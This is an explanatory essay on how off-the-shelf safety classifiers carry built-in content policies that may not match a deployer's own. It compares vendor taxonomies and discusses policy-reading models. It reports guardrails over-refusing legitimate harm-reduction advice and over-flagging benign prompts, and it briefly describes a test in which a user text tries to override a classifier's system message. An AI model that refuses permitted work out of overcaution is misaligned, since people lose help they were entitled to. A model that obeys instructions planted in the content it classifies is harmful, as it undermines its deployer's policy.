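# When an off-the-shelf safety classifier enforces a policy its deployer did not choose

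## How a content policy gets inside a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts whether a piece of text or an image breaks a content policy, a set of rules about what people or AI systems may publish. Social networks, forums and games run these models on what their users post. Companies that build chatbots run them on what users type and what the chatbot answers, and usually call them guard or guardrail models. Training a classifier requires many labelled examples, so most organisations use somebody else's. OpenAI offers its moderation model as a free online service, and Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama Guard models (the numbers that make up the trained network).

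The provider is the organisation that trains the classifier and offers it to others, and the deployer is the organisation or community that uses it on its own users or product. The provider sets most of the rules before it knows who the deployer will be, and they come with the model as its built-in policy. Some of these rules are documented, but others exist only as patterns the model learned from its training data.

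### From message to decision

OpenAI's *Moderation* guide gives a full example in which someone submits a single frame from a war film. The model gives the image a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, and a higher score means more confidence that the image belongs in that category. The frame scores 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence, and close to 0 for the other eleven. A score above a cut-off, called the threshold, counts as a violation. The result here is true for "violence", false for "graphic violence", and true for the overall flag.

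Someone then has to decide what to do with flagged content. OpenAI advises deployers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block content automatically. Microsoft's filters block content by default when it exceeds the severity threshold, so the request fails and an error message names the category responsible. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* guide describes a simpler output for Llama Guard 4, a Meta model from April 2025. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on the next.

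The flag on the war film frame was correct under OpenAI's definition of violence, which covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. A film archive that blocked the image because of that flag would still have blocked something it wanted to show.

### A charity and a generic filter

A hypothetical charity runs a chat service for people who use drugs, with a chatbot, volunteers and a forum. The charity practices harm reduction, a public-health approach that tries to make drug use less dangerous without asking people to stop first. The National Harm Reduction Coalition's *Harm Reduction Issues* page describes the aim as lowering the risk of HIV, hepatitis C and overdose through safer-use advice. The charity's policy therefore allows such advice, but it forbids anyone to sell drugs through the service.

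A user tells the charity's chatbot that he has bought some pills and will take them tonight. The chatbot answers, "Don't use alone. Test for fentanyl first, start with a small amount, and keep naloxone where someone can reach it." (Fentanyl is a very strong opioid that turns up in other drugs; naloxone reverses an opioid overdose.) The charity runs the chatbot to give replies like this, but a generic classifier could flag it on several grounds. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's definitions, lists responses that enable "drug crimes (ex: creating or using regulated substances)" and, separately, responses that contain specialised medical advice. OpenAI's category "illicit" covers advice on how to commit illicit acts. Read literally, those definitions could cover this reply, but only testing would show whether a particular model flags it.

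The charity's position has mainstream support. US federal agencies endorse naloxone and most states permit fentanyl test strips, according to *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law. In *HRIPBench*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) warn that the guardrails inside language models may take a prohibitionist stance and so censor vital harm-reduction information. They also found that the models are unsafe advisers. Without reference material, GPT-4.1 got 12% of yes-or-no questions about safe use wrong, which was about as good as most of the eleven models tested. The charity therefore has good reason to filter its chatbot, but mostly for faults that a generic filter isn't designed to find.

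A second example is a forum post that reads, "Fresh batch in, ten each, message me, can drop off tonight." The charity forbids it, but OpenAI's definition of "illicit" requires advice or instruction, and a seller's notice contains neither.

### Where the policy enters

A content policy first enters a classifier through its list of categories. A classifier trained on a published list, or taxonomy, can report only what the list names. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* page lists four categories of harmful content: violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. The dealer's message fits none of them. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen categories, based on a taxonomy from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. In *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons lets users of its standard omit two categories, sexual content and specialised advice, because their harm depends on the setting. It includes drug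 crimes in the minimum set of hazards that it says should apply to every model in every region.

A category's definition matters more than its name, and small changes of wording can reverse an outcome. MLCommons gives "unlawfully creating or using regulated substances" as its example of drug crimes. The Llama Guard 4 card drops the word "unlawfully", and the sample category text in Meta's guide to the same model uses "creating or trafficking narcotics" instead. A reader who applied that last version would allow the chatbot's safer-use reply and flag the dealer, which is nearly the charity's own policy. For medical advice, MLCommons makes an exception if the response carries a disclaimer, but the definition on the Llama Guard 4 card does not. Sometimes a definition follows one country's law. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues,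 2022), the technical paper behind OpenAI's moderation model, separates out sexual content showing acts that could be illegal in real life, and notes that this mapped most closely to what is illegal in the United States.

However, a model learns largely from examples that annotators have labelled by following instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much those instructions matter by giving three groups of 20 annotators the same 200 Twitter posts to mark as hateful or not. Annotators who were asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful agreed with each other 73.9% of the time on average. Those given detailed guidelines agreed 93.7% of the time. Those given only a short definition of hate speech agreed 72.5% of the time, no better than the group that went by their feelings. That result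 should worry anyone who judges a classifier by its published taxonomy, because a taxonomy entry is about as long as the short definition.

Instructions also determine what annotators ignore. Under the MLCommons guidance, they are to judge by the policy regardless of their personal views and assume benign intent when a case is truly ambiguous. For medical advice, they are to check for advice and for a disclaimer but disregard whether the advice appears true, even though truth matters most for a chatbot that tells people how to survive the night.

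Annotators use their own judgment where the instructions don't cover a case, so it matters who they are. Six university students in their early twenties labelled *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a safety-classification dataset, as part of their coursework. The toxicity benchmark in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) used sixteen annotators, all men from one country with some training in machine learning. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney et al., 2025), a training set from NVIDIA, used twelve annotators and collected at least three labels for each item. Agreement was about 74%, and a majority vote settled disagreements. If the majority labelled a conversation unsafe, three language models voted on whether the chatbot's response was harmful or only the user's message.

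Language models also disagree with each other. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five of them label chatbot responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances. Any two disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items. They also instructed GPT-4o to treat drug-related content as safe, then fitted a small, readable model to the labels it produced. The fitted model contained no rules about drugs. An annotator's views would similarly affect a classifier, whether the annotator shared the charity's outlook or found all talk of drugs alarming, even if the written policy stayed the same.

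The mix of training examples adds rules that nobody wrote. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), doubling the share of safe examples can move borderline content from unsafe to safe. Markov and colleagues found that early versions of OpenAI's model marked the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They countered this with 69,000 constructed examples that attached the same unkind adjectives to groups of people and to objects such as a "black blanket", which reduced the bias but did not remove it.

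The threshold for flagging content is also part of the policy. Microsoft filters at medium severity unless the deployer changes the setting. A deployer that uses OpenAI's ready-made flag adopts OpenAI's cut-offs; the war film would have passed with a violence cut-off of 0.9. Deployers can apply their own cut-offs to the scores, but OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibration, since the same cut-off could flag different content after an upgrade.

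The hazards missing from a classifier's list are the hardest to notice, because nothing in the output points to them. Ghosh and colleagues gave their annotators an "Other" box for describing any hazard that the twelve main categories missed. The answers yielded nine more categories, including malware, fraud and manipulation. An omission can even look like clearance. OpenAI's model checks images for violence, self-harm and sexual content, but it checks for hate, harassment and illicit advice only in text, and an image sent alone scores 0 in the unsupported categories. If a user uploaded a photographed page of instructions for buying drugs, the charity would receive a score of 0 for "illicit" because the model had not checked the image for it.

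### Two gaps and two kinds of wrong result

A classifier's behavior can differ from what its deployer wants for two reasons. The drafting gap is the difference between what the deployer intends and what it has written down. The charity's rule, "no drug sales", doesn't settle whether a user may ask what a fair price would be or offer to share a purchase with a friend at cost, though the staff may have firm views on both. The enforcement gap is the difference between the written policy and what the model does. In Meta's own test on English text, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the chatbot responses that broke Meta's policy and wrongly flagged 11% of those that did not. These figures measure the model against the policy it was trained on, so they don't include any mismatch between that policy and what another deployer wants.

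The gaps need different fixes. Oesterling and colleagues examined a dataset in which 123 people had rated chatbot responses to provocative users. Some raters marked a harmless response as unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their task was to judge the response alone. Training the raters better would fix that. Others marked a response as unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting. The policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough, so more training cannot help until someone decides what the rule should be. Oesterling and colleagues add that vague wording is often hard to separate from a real difference in values, since clarifying the wording usually means choosing whose values to follow.

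A wrong result can also be either a policy mismatch or a plain error. If the classifier flags the chatbot's safer-use reply because the classifier's policy forbids help with drug use, it has applied its own rules correctly and the result is a policy mismatch, wrong only for the charity. Flagging a message that both policies allow is a plain error. The table lists the combinations for a classifier whose built-in policy forbids any help with using or buying drugs but, like OpenAI's definition, covers only advice and instruction.

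| Message | Charity's policy | Built-in policy | Output | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-use advice | Allows | Forbids | Flag | Policy mismatch (over-flagging) |
| "Fresh batch in, ten each" | Forbids | Allows | No flag | Policy mismatch (under-flagging) |
| "My train is late again" | Allows | Allows | Flag | Error |
| A dealer's guide to placing an order | Forbids | Forbids | No flag | Error |
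| Safer-use advice | Allows | Forbids | No flag | Error that happens to suit the charity |

In the last row, the charity may be content with the classifier only because it applies the provider's policy inaccurately. An upgrade that brings the model closer to that policy would then make the service worse.

Researchers who reuse each other's test data can also inherit its policy assumptions. *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt safety checks to new policies, audits existing test sets under a policy assembled from MLCommons and OpenAI rules. The audit had to reverse some of the original labels, but *CourtGuard* does not treat them as mistakes, because many reflected different policy assumptions, coarser or finer labelling, or borderline cases. Meta publishes no comparison between Llama Guard 4 and its rivals because those models typically follow other policies.

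It can be hard to tell from a classifier's outputs whether a consistent pattern is a fault or an unwritten rule. OpenAI regarded the flag on "black women." as a fault and set about correcting it, but a deployer that saw only the outputs could have taken the pattern for a rule.

### Counting the mistakes

People commonly evaluate classifiers with three measures. Recall is the share of all violations that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

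Suppose the charity's service carries 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 (1%) break its rules. Its classifier flags 90% of the violations (its recall) and 5% of the permitted messages (its false-alarm rate). It therefore catches 900 violations, misses 100, and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 permitted messages. Precision is 900 ÷ (900 + 4,950), or about 15%, so roughly five of every six flagged messages broke no rule. F1 is about 26%.

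The classifier's precision is low mostly because violations are rare. On a test set in which half the messages were violations, the same classifier would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 92%. Violations can also be much rarer than they are in the charity's traffic. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and threatening hate in 0.017%. At the rate for self-harm, 100,000 messages contain 40 violations. The classifier would catch 36 of them and raise some 5,000 false alarms, for a precision below 1%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is no help in detecting this problem. The charity's classifier is 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. For this reason, Markov and colleagues stopped using accuracy to check their annotators and instead audited a small sample of likely violations in each category.

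All of these figures depend on whose policy defines a violation. Suppose 10,000 of the messages the charity permits each day contain safer-use advice, and the classifier flags 9,000 of them because its built-in policy forbids such advice. It still wrongly flags 5% of the other 89,000 permitted messages, which adds 4,450, and catches 900 of the 1,000 messages that both policies forbid. Of the 14,350 messages flagged each day, 9,900 are correctly flagged under the provider's policy, a precision of 69%, but only 900 are under the charity's, a precision of 6%. Raising the threshold will not help much if the model scores the advice as highly as the messages both policies forbid.

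## The case for one shared policy built into the classifier

Most deployers are not much like the charity. A furniture shop that adds a chatbot to its website has no considered view on drug advice or political satire, and probably nobody on staff who could write one. A fixed-taxonomy classifier is trained on one list of categories, which the deployer can switch off or tune but not redefine. It gives the shop a workable set of rules on the first day.

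### What the deployer gets

A classifier's built-in rules have a lot of work behind them. The Qwen Team, Alibaba's language-model group, trained its Qwen3Guard models on more than 1.19 million examples. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, some were matched pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", to keep the model from learning to treat the word "make" as a sign of danger.

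Providers also test their categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each of the thirteen categories. This measure summarises precision across all possible thresholds and reaches 1 for a perfect ranking. On text, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The lower scores show a deployer where to be careful. A deployer that invented its own category would start without any such scores.

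Another Alibaba group argues in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model of that name, that a new proprietary standard could introduce its own biases and inconsistencies. The group therefore adopted S-Eval, an existing open taxonomy with 28 categories, and relabelled training data from many public sources to match. Some labels flipped between safe and unsafe, and the group removed flipped examples amounting to about 10% of the data. This made the training signal more consistent, but it also removed cases on which reasonable policies differ, which a deployer with unusual rules would want the model to have seen.

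A common list also makes models comparable, which would let the furniture shop choose between them quickly. Hugging Face's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety 4B*, a post about an NVIDIA model, gives comparability as a benefit of keeping NVIDIA's categories close to those of MLCommons. Mozilla.ai, which maintains software for running different guard models in the same way, publishes results from one shared test program. Its *Llama Guard* page reports that Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless but alarming-sounding questions in a test set called XSTest, and 13% in a similar set called OR-Bench. Its *Nemotron Content Safety* page reports 26% and 67% for an NVIDIA model.

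Speed and cost matter when a classifier has to read every message. Llama Guard 4 runs on a single graphics processor. In the Qwen Team's tests, the smallest Qwen3Guard model, a twentieth of the size, beat Llama Guard 4 on six of seven sets of English prompts when run in the stricter of its two modes. These models need to write very few words. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains how to get a score from the first token (a word or part of one) that the model produces, to which a deployer can then apply a threshold. Even so, a check with Llama Guard 3 takes between half a second and two seconds on the platform that the German company Aleph Alpha describes in *Guardrails*.

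*SingGuard* (2026) also supports the fast, fixed approach, even though Ant Group's researchers designed its model to follow policies that change from one request to the next. The paper says that in most high-volume moderation the policy is stable and the content unambiguous, so a direct verdict is reliable enough and much faster. It also says that long reasoning often adds little accuracy on routine cases.

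Some harms seem to call for the same rule everywhere. No legitimate deployer needs a classifier that permits child sexual abuse material, and if every deployer can rewrite the policy, some will weaken it by accident or on purpose. This is probably the best argument for a built-in policy, although it supports a short list of absolute rules better than it supports a long taxonomy.

Even on the sexual abuse of children, the wording varies. Meta's model card, as copied in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, covers responses that "describe" such abuse. Read literally, this includes a survivor's account of what happened to her. The same account would fall outside OpenAI's category, which covers sexual content involving someone under 18, because OpenAI defines sexual content mainly as content meant to arouse. OpenAI also checks for this category only in text.

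### Seven published lists

The table below lists the harm categories of seven classifiers or services. Google's categories come from *ShieldGemma* (2024), NVIDIA's from its *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*, Microsoft's from its *Content filter severity levels* and Amazon's from AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*. Code interpreter abuse, which Meta added to the MLCommons hazards, means carrying out an attack by using an AI system's ability to run code.

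| Provider | Classifier | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | 14: violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex crimes; child exploitation; defamation; specialised advice; privacy; intellectual property; indiscriminate weapons; hate; self-harm; sexual content; elections; code interpreter abuse |
| Qwen Team | Qwen3Guard | 9: violent; non-violent illegal acts; sexual content or acts; personal information; suicide and self-harm; unethical acts; politically sensitive topics; copyright violation; jailbreak (attempts to override the chatbot's instructions, in user messages only) |
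| NVIDIA | Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | 22: violence; sexual; criminal planning or confessions; guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; suicide and self-harm; sexual (minor); hate; privacy; harassment; threat; profanity; needs caution; manipulation; fraud; malware; high-risk government decision-making; political, misinformation or conspiracy; copyright; unauthorised advice; illegal activity; immoral or unethical |
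| Google | ShieldGemma | 6: sexually explicit; hate speech; dangerous content; harassment; violence; obscenity and profanity |
| OpenAI | Moderation endpoint | 13: harassment; threatening harassment; hate; threatening hate; illicit advice; violent illicit advice; self-harm; self-harm intent; self-harm instructions; sexual; sexual (minors); violence; graphic violence |
| Microsoft | Azure filters | 4: hate and fairness; sexual; violence; self-harm |
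| AWS | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5: hate; insults; sexual; violence; misconduct |

Google's six categories are defaults, because ShieldGemma takes a written policy as part of its input. NVIDIA has published another version of its list with 23 categories and "Other" inserted at number 14, so the code S22 means "Immoral/Unethical" in one list and "Illegal Activity" in the other. Software that acts on the code alone would apply the wrong rule, without raising an error, if the deployer changed models.

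### The same subject in different words

Every list includes sexual content. Qwen3Guard has the broadest definition, "any sexual imagery, references, or descriptions featuring individuals", which taken literally covers a nurse's explanation of how a couple should use a condom. OpenAI exempts sex education, and Google permits medical and scientific terms used in it. Meta's model card forbids only "erotica", but the sample text in its prompt guide also forbids depictions of nude adults. AWS includes sexual interest expressed through indirect references to body parts or physical traits, so a dating app that enforced its definition could block users' compliments.

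Some lists forbid specific acts involving drugs, while others come close to forbidding the topic. *YuFeng-XGuard* covers "discussion related to the manufacturing, trafficking, or abuse of illegal drugs". That would catch the dealer's notice that OpenAI's definition misses, but also a former user's memoir and much of what people come to the charity to talk about. Qwen3Guard forbids guidance on "unauthorized drug production" and doesn't mention drug use. However, its self-harm category includes detailing methods for dangerous activities that could lead to serious injury or death, and a cautious reader could put safer-use advice there. AWS's definition of misconduct includes both seeking and providing information about criminal activity, so the user's question may count as misconduct too.

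The OpenAI, Google and AWS lists have no category for political falsehood, and neither do the four harm categories Microsoft applies to text. Meta forbids factual errors about electoral systems and processes, such as a wrong polling date, but warns that judging them may take up-to-date knowledge that Llama Guard 4 lacks. Qwen3Guard forbids a much broader range: deliberate, demonstrable falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or cause social harm. A made-up story about a minister's secret illness would break that rule, but it would break Meta's policy only if it also counted as defamation, which requires likely injury to the minister's reputation. Such differences affect test scores. On the Qwen Team's own Chinese-language test of politically sensitive prompts, Llama Guard 4 reached an F1 of 18.9, against 88.6 for the largest Qwen3Guard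 model.

Vendors also put the same falsehood under different categories. Microsoft treats Holocaust denial as hate, while Google puts "denial of tragic events" under harassment. An insult-comedy forum that switched off Google's harassment category could lose the rule on denial without noticing.

The word "unethical" leaves the most for the model to interpret. Qwen3Guard's policy forbids "any immoral or unethical content or acts", including insults, stereotypes and legal behaviour that people still consider wrong. NVIDIA has categories called "Immoral/Unethical" and "Needs Caution". YuFeng-XGuard's version names academic cheating and extreme selfishness. Its policy forbids a chatbot from writing an essay that a student will hand in as her own, while nothing in Meta's list clearly does. These are literal readings, and a trained model may behave differently.

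### What a deployer can adjust

Providers do offer controls, the bluntest of which switches a category off. Microsoft also lets deployers filter by severity, from "safe" through "low" and "medium" to "high", and its *Harm categories* describes a finer scale for text that runs from 0 to 7. But Microsoft also defines what each level covers. At medium severity for violence, it lists both historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it and instructions for violence against a person, with an example that recommends travelling to another city to shoot a stranger. The default setting filters both. A history site that raised its threshold to high to let its lessons through would also stop filtering the instructions. Some lessons might pass anyway, since the "safe" level allows violence-related terms in educational and historical contexts. A low threshold for self-harm, meanwhile, would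 flag a message from a bereaved person who admits to thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice, because Microsoft gives such a message as an example of low severity.

AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Amazon's filters work on confidence. At low strength they remove only content classified as harmful with high confidence, and at high strength they also remove content classified as harmful with low confidence. Microsoft's and Amazon's filters can therefore treat the same sentence in opposite ways. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low severity, so its default filter allows it. The sentence is also clearly an insult, and if Amazon's model classifies it as one with high confidence, the insults filter will remove it at every strength except "none".

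The names of the settings add to the confusion. "Low" is the weakest filter at Amazon but the strongest at Microsoft, where it flags everything from low severity upwards. Microsoft's page nonetheless describes it as the "least restrictive setting", so a deployer who relied on that description to choose a lenient filter would get the strictest one.

OpenAI calibrates its scores to reflect how likely content is to match a category, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. An otherwise quiet scene with one clear punch could therefore score higher for violence than an ambiguous depiction of a massacre.

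Deployers can also choose what happens after the classifier flags content. AWS offers a mode that detects and reports without blocking. Aleph Alpha lets each application allow, label or block each category. A labelled message still reaches the chatbot, with a notice that names the flagged categories, so the chatbot can decline or answer only the harmless part. One of the company's sample configurations labels everything by default and blocks only child exploitation, which fits the idea of a few absolute rules.

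A filter's effect also depends on whether it checks users' messages or the chatbot's answers. In some of Meta's internal tests, checking messages cut violations more but also raised the refusal rate more. AWS lets deployers set a different filter strength for each.

None of these controls changes how a category is defined. The charity wants to permit safer-use advice and forbid dealing. Llama Guard 4 groups drug crimes with fraud, threats, labour trafficking and hacking as non-violent crimes, so switching off that category to permit the advice would remove the charity's protection against all of them. NVIDIA's longer list gives controlled substances their own category, so switching it off would remove less protection, but it would still permit dealing along with the advice. Labelling would attach the same notice to advice and dealing, and a different threshold would not separate them if their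 scores are similar.

Adding a category comes closer to what the charity needs. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* describes custom categories that extend the predefined ones, and Aleph Alpha lets deployers append their own to the sixteen defaults, which always stay in the text the model reads. The charity could turn off the default that covers drug offences and add a category for drug sales. But it would then have written its own policy, and no provider would have tested the new category.

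Meta's guide even invites deployers to rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt, which makes Llama Guard something of a hybrid between a shared policy and a custom one. But Meta trained the model on its own policy, so an edited description may not override what the model learned. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* describes a newer model with both a standard taxonomy mode and a custom policy mode. Several providers now offer their shared policy as a default, which is easier to defend than one that deployers cannot replace.

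### Qwen3Guard and its "controversial" label

The Qwen Team tried to keep one taxonomy while acknowledging that deployers disagree about what counts as unsafe. In its October 2025 report, the team argues that a choice between "safe" and "unsafe" cannot serve applications with different tolerances. Qwen3Guard therefore adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. A deployer can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

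Annotators rarely labelled examples "controversial", so the team produced that label mechanically. It split the training data into two halves and trained two models on the first half, each with a different mix of safe and unsafe examples. The mix shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the team tuned it to make one model as conservative as possible on a validation set and the other as permissive as possible. Both models then labelled the second half of the data, and any example they labelled differently was marked controversial. The team repeated the process with the halves swapped, then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help clean up labelling errors.

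This is clever, but the "controversial" label only marks content near the edge of a single policy, where changing the training mix was enough to change the verdict. Deployers may also disagree about content far from that edge. If both of the team's models had confidently marked safer-use advice as unsafe, the classifier would have labeled it unsafe in both modes, however strongly the charity disagreed.

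The effect on test scores is nevertheless large. These are the F1 scores, out of 100, of the model with 8 billion parameters on seven sets of English prompts:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |

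Loose mode scores 14 points higher than strict mode on ToxicChat and 15 points lower on Aegis, though both use the same weights. A difference in policy can produce gaps like these even when the classifier makes no mistakes. Suppose a test set has 100 plainly unsafe prompts, 50 controversial ones and any number of safe ones, and a classifier sorts them all perfectly. If the labellers considered the controversial prompts acceptable, loose mode gets an F1 of 100. Strict mode flags 150 prompts, of which 100 count as violations, so its precision is 67%, its recall 100% and its F1 80. If the labellers considered the controversial prompts unacceptable, strict mode gets an F1 of 100, and loose mode gets 80 because it catches only 100 of the 150 violations.

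The Qwen Team gives the same explanation for its own results, that Aegis follows a stricter policy while ToxicChat and OpenAI's set are more permissive. The strict and loose modes hardly differ on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, presumably because few of the prompts are borderline. As a check, the team trained a model with 4 billion parameters without the third label. It scored 71.1 on ToxicChat, between the 66.2 of the strict mode and the 80.9 of the loose mode with the label, and its Aegis score also fell between theirs. A classifier with one fixed boundary is a compromise that fits neither set particularly well.

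Other models show the same pattern, and their ranking can reverse from one test set to another. In the Qwen Team's tests, WildGuard, an open guard model, scored 89.4 on Aegis, while the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored 70.3. On OpenAI's set, ShieldGemma scored 82.1 and WildGuard scored 72.1.

The test sets disagree more about users' prompts than about chatbots' responses. The Qwen Team suspects that this is because test designers have different attitudes to risk. Some let a borderline question through and trust the chatbot to answer it safely, while others would block it even if the answer would have been harmless. The charity would surely take the first view, since its users can hardly ask for help without mentioning drugs.

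The choice of mode can matter even more outside English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.1 in strict mode and 74.8 in loose mode in English. Across 30 of the less widely used languages, it averaged 83.9 in strict mode and 43.9 in loose mode. A deployer that picked loose mode after testing in English could unknowingly switch off much of the filter for its other users.

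The Qwen Team reports a headline average of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter model on the seven English sets, the best of any model it tested, but it calculated that average by taking the better mode for each set. A deployer has to choose one mode in advance, and the average is then 86.2 with strict mode or 86.3 with loose mode. Both are slightly below the 87.0 average of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, an older model with no modes to choose from.

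## The case for a policy that the deployer writes and the model reads

The charity could write its drug rule in a few lines: "Flag any message that offers, seeks or arranges a sale of drugs. Do not flag advice on taking drugs more safely, or people's accounts of their own use." No combination of switches and thresholds on the published taxonomies can express that rule. A policy-reading classifier takes both the rule and the message as input and checks the message against the rule. If the model does this well, it flags "Fresh batch in, ten each" and passes the safer-use reply. The charity can change the rule by editing its text.

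### Why the rules should be an input

Deployers disagree for good reasons. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the August 2026 announcement of one such model, gives the example of content suited to a cybersecurity research tool that could do harm on a mental-health platform. A school and the charity could likewise reach opposite verdicts on the safer-use reply without either making a mistake, so better training can't settle their disagreement.

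Many rules also have little to do with the usual harms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) mentions a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to catch fake reviews. A general taxonomy is unlikely to have a category for either.

OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier learns its rule from labelled examples and never receives the policy itself. Changing the rule therefore means relabelling the examples and training again. The charity has no labelled messages and no staff to label them. The delay from retraining matters even to a large company. OpenAI often launches a new model under strict rules and relaxes them as it learns about the risks, which is much easier when the rules are text.

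Large platforms also run on written rules already. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues make this point in *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small policy-reading model from the company Zentropi. According to Harvard Law School, Willner was head of content policy at Meta and head of trust and safety at OpenAI. *CoPE* argues that platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. They write exacting, black-and-white codes so that thousands of people reach the same verdict, and they reserve careful judgment for a tiny fraction of cases. A model that applied the same code would take over a job that already consists of following instructions.

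The furniture shop, which has no policy and nobody to write one, can borrow a text. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set of ready-made teen-safety policies in the form of prompts for its model. A shop that pastes in somebody else's policy gets a default on the first day, much as it would from a fixed-taxonomy classifier, but it can read every line and delete the ones that don't fit. The weakness is that the provider hasn't tested the edited text, just as it hasn't tested a category that a deployer adds to a fixed list. A deployer can also run a fixed classifier for child sexual abuse material alongside a policy-reading one for everything else.

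The case for a deployer-written policy depends on whether the model can follow an unfamiliar policy instead of relying on what it learned about harmful content in training. Developers have tried quite different ways to achieve this.

### Models that reason before they answer

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 as downloadable weights in two sizes, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The model takes a policy and a piece of content and writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents software that supplies the policy as the system message, the instructions a language model receives before the user's text. The model's reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". In its reasoning about the dealer's notice, the model might identify "ten each" as a price and "drop off" as a delivery, then match both to the charity's ban on sales.

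The approach comes from Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, in which the model received a policy and some content and was rewarded when its judgment matched that of human experts. The reward depended only on the verdict, so the model had to learn on its own how to reason from the policy to the verdict.

NVIDIA offers a much smaller reasoning classifier, with 4 billion parameters. It takes the user's prompt, the chatbot's response and a policy, and gives the prompt and the response separate labels of harmful or unharmful. In one of the company's examples, a user asks how to shoplift and the chatbot refuses. The classifier first generates an explanation that the request concerns theft and the refusal is harmless, then labels the prompt harmful and the response unharmful. Another example replaces the standard list of 22 categories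 with a single sentence forbidding investment advice.

To train the model, NVIDIA had a larger one, Qwen3-32B, write explanations for existing labels, then shortened each explanation to one sentence so that the finished model would reason briefly and answer sooner. Many of those labels come from NVIDIA's Aegis2.0 dataset, so the model learned to explain verdicts largely under one provider's policy. NVIDIA warns that performance may degrade on very specific custom policies, but deployers with such policies have the most reason to want this kind of model.

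Deployers can switch the reasoning off. NVIDIA recommends leaving it on for complex or novel policies and considers the fast mode, which skips it, very effective for its standard categories. Reasoning is slower because language models produce one token at a time, and each token takes another round of computation. NVIDIA's sample code allows up to 400 tokens with reasoning and 100 without. According to *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026), generative models take seconds per check, which is why live chat has long relied on fixed classifiers. Safety reasoning has also used as much as 16% of total compute in some of OpenAI's launches.

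OpenAI's own remedy is to reason about less content. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it runs small, fast classifiers over everything and sends only the content they flag to Safety Reasoner. In other cases it lets the content through, reasons in the background and intervenes if the verdict is bad. The two-stage arrangement saves a great deal of computation, but it reintroduces a built-in policy at the first stage. Suppose the charity put a fixed drug classifier in front of gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning model could approve safer-use advice that the classifier had wrongly flagged, but it would never receive a dealer's notice that the classifier had let through.

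The written reasoning helps a deployer see which line of the policy led to a verdict, but it isn't proof. In its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy.

A model that follows a written policy may also follow instructions in the text it is classifying. In an OpenAI test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" although the system message forbade it. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI built it. The test used chat, a use that OpenAI advises against, so it doesn't measure how often an instruction in a forum post could override the charity's policy. Still, anyone planning to give the model strangers' text along with the policy should probably test for this.

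### Training on policies that contradict each other

A language model already has a general sense of what people find hateful or obscene. If its developer trains it on one hate-speech policy and thousands of labelled posts, it can classify nearly all of them correctly without using the policy, because the policy mostly agrees with that general sense. Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE's training method, which they call contradictory example training, to make this shortcut fail.

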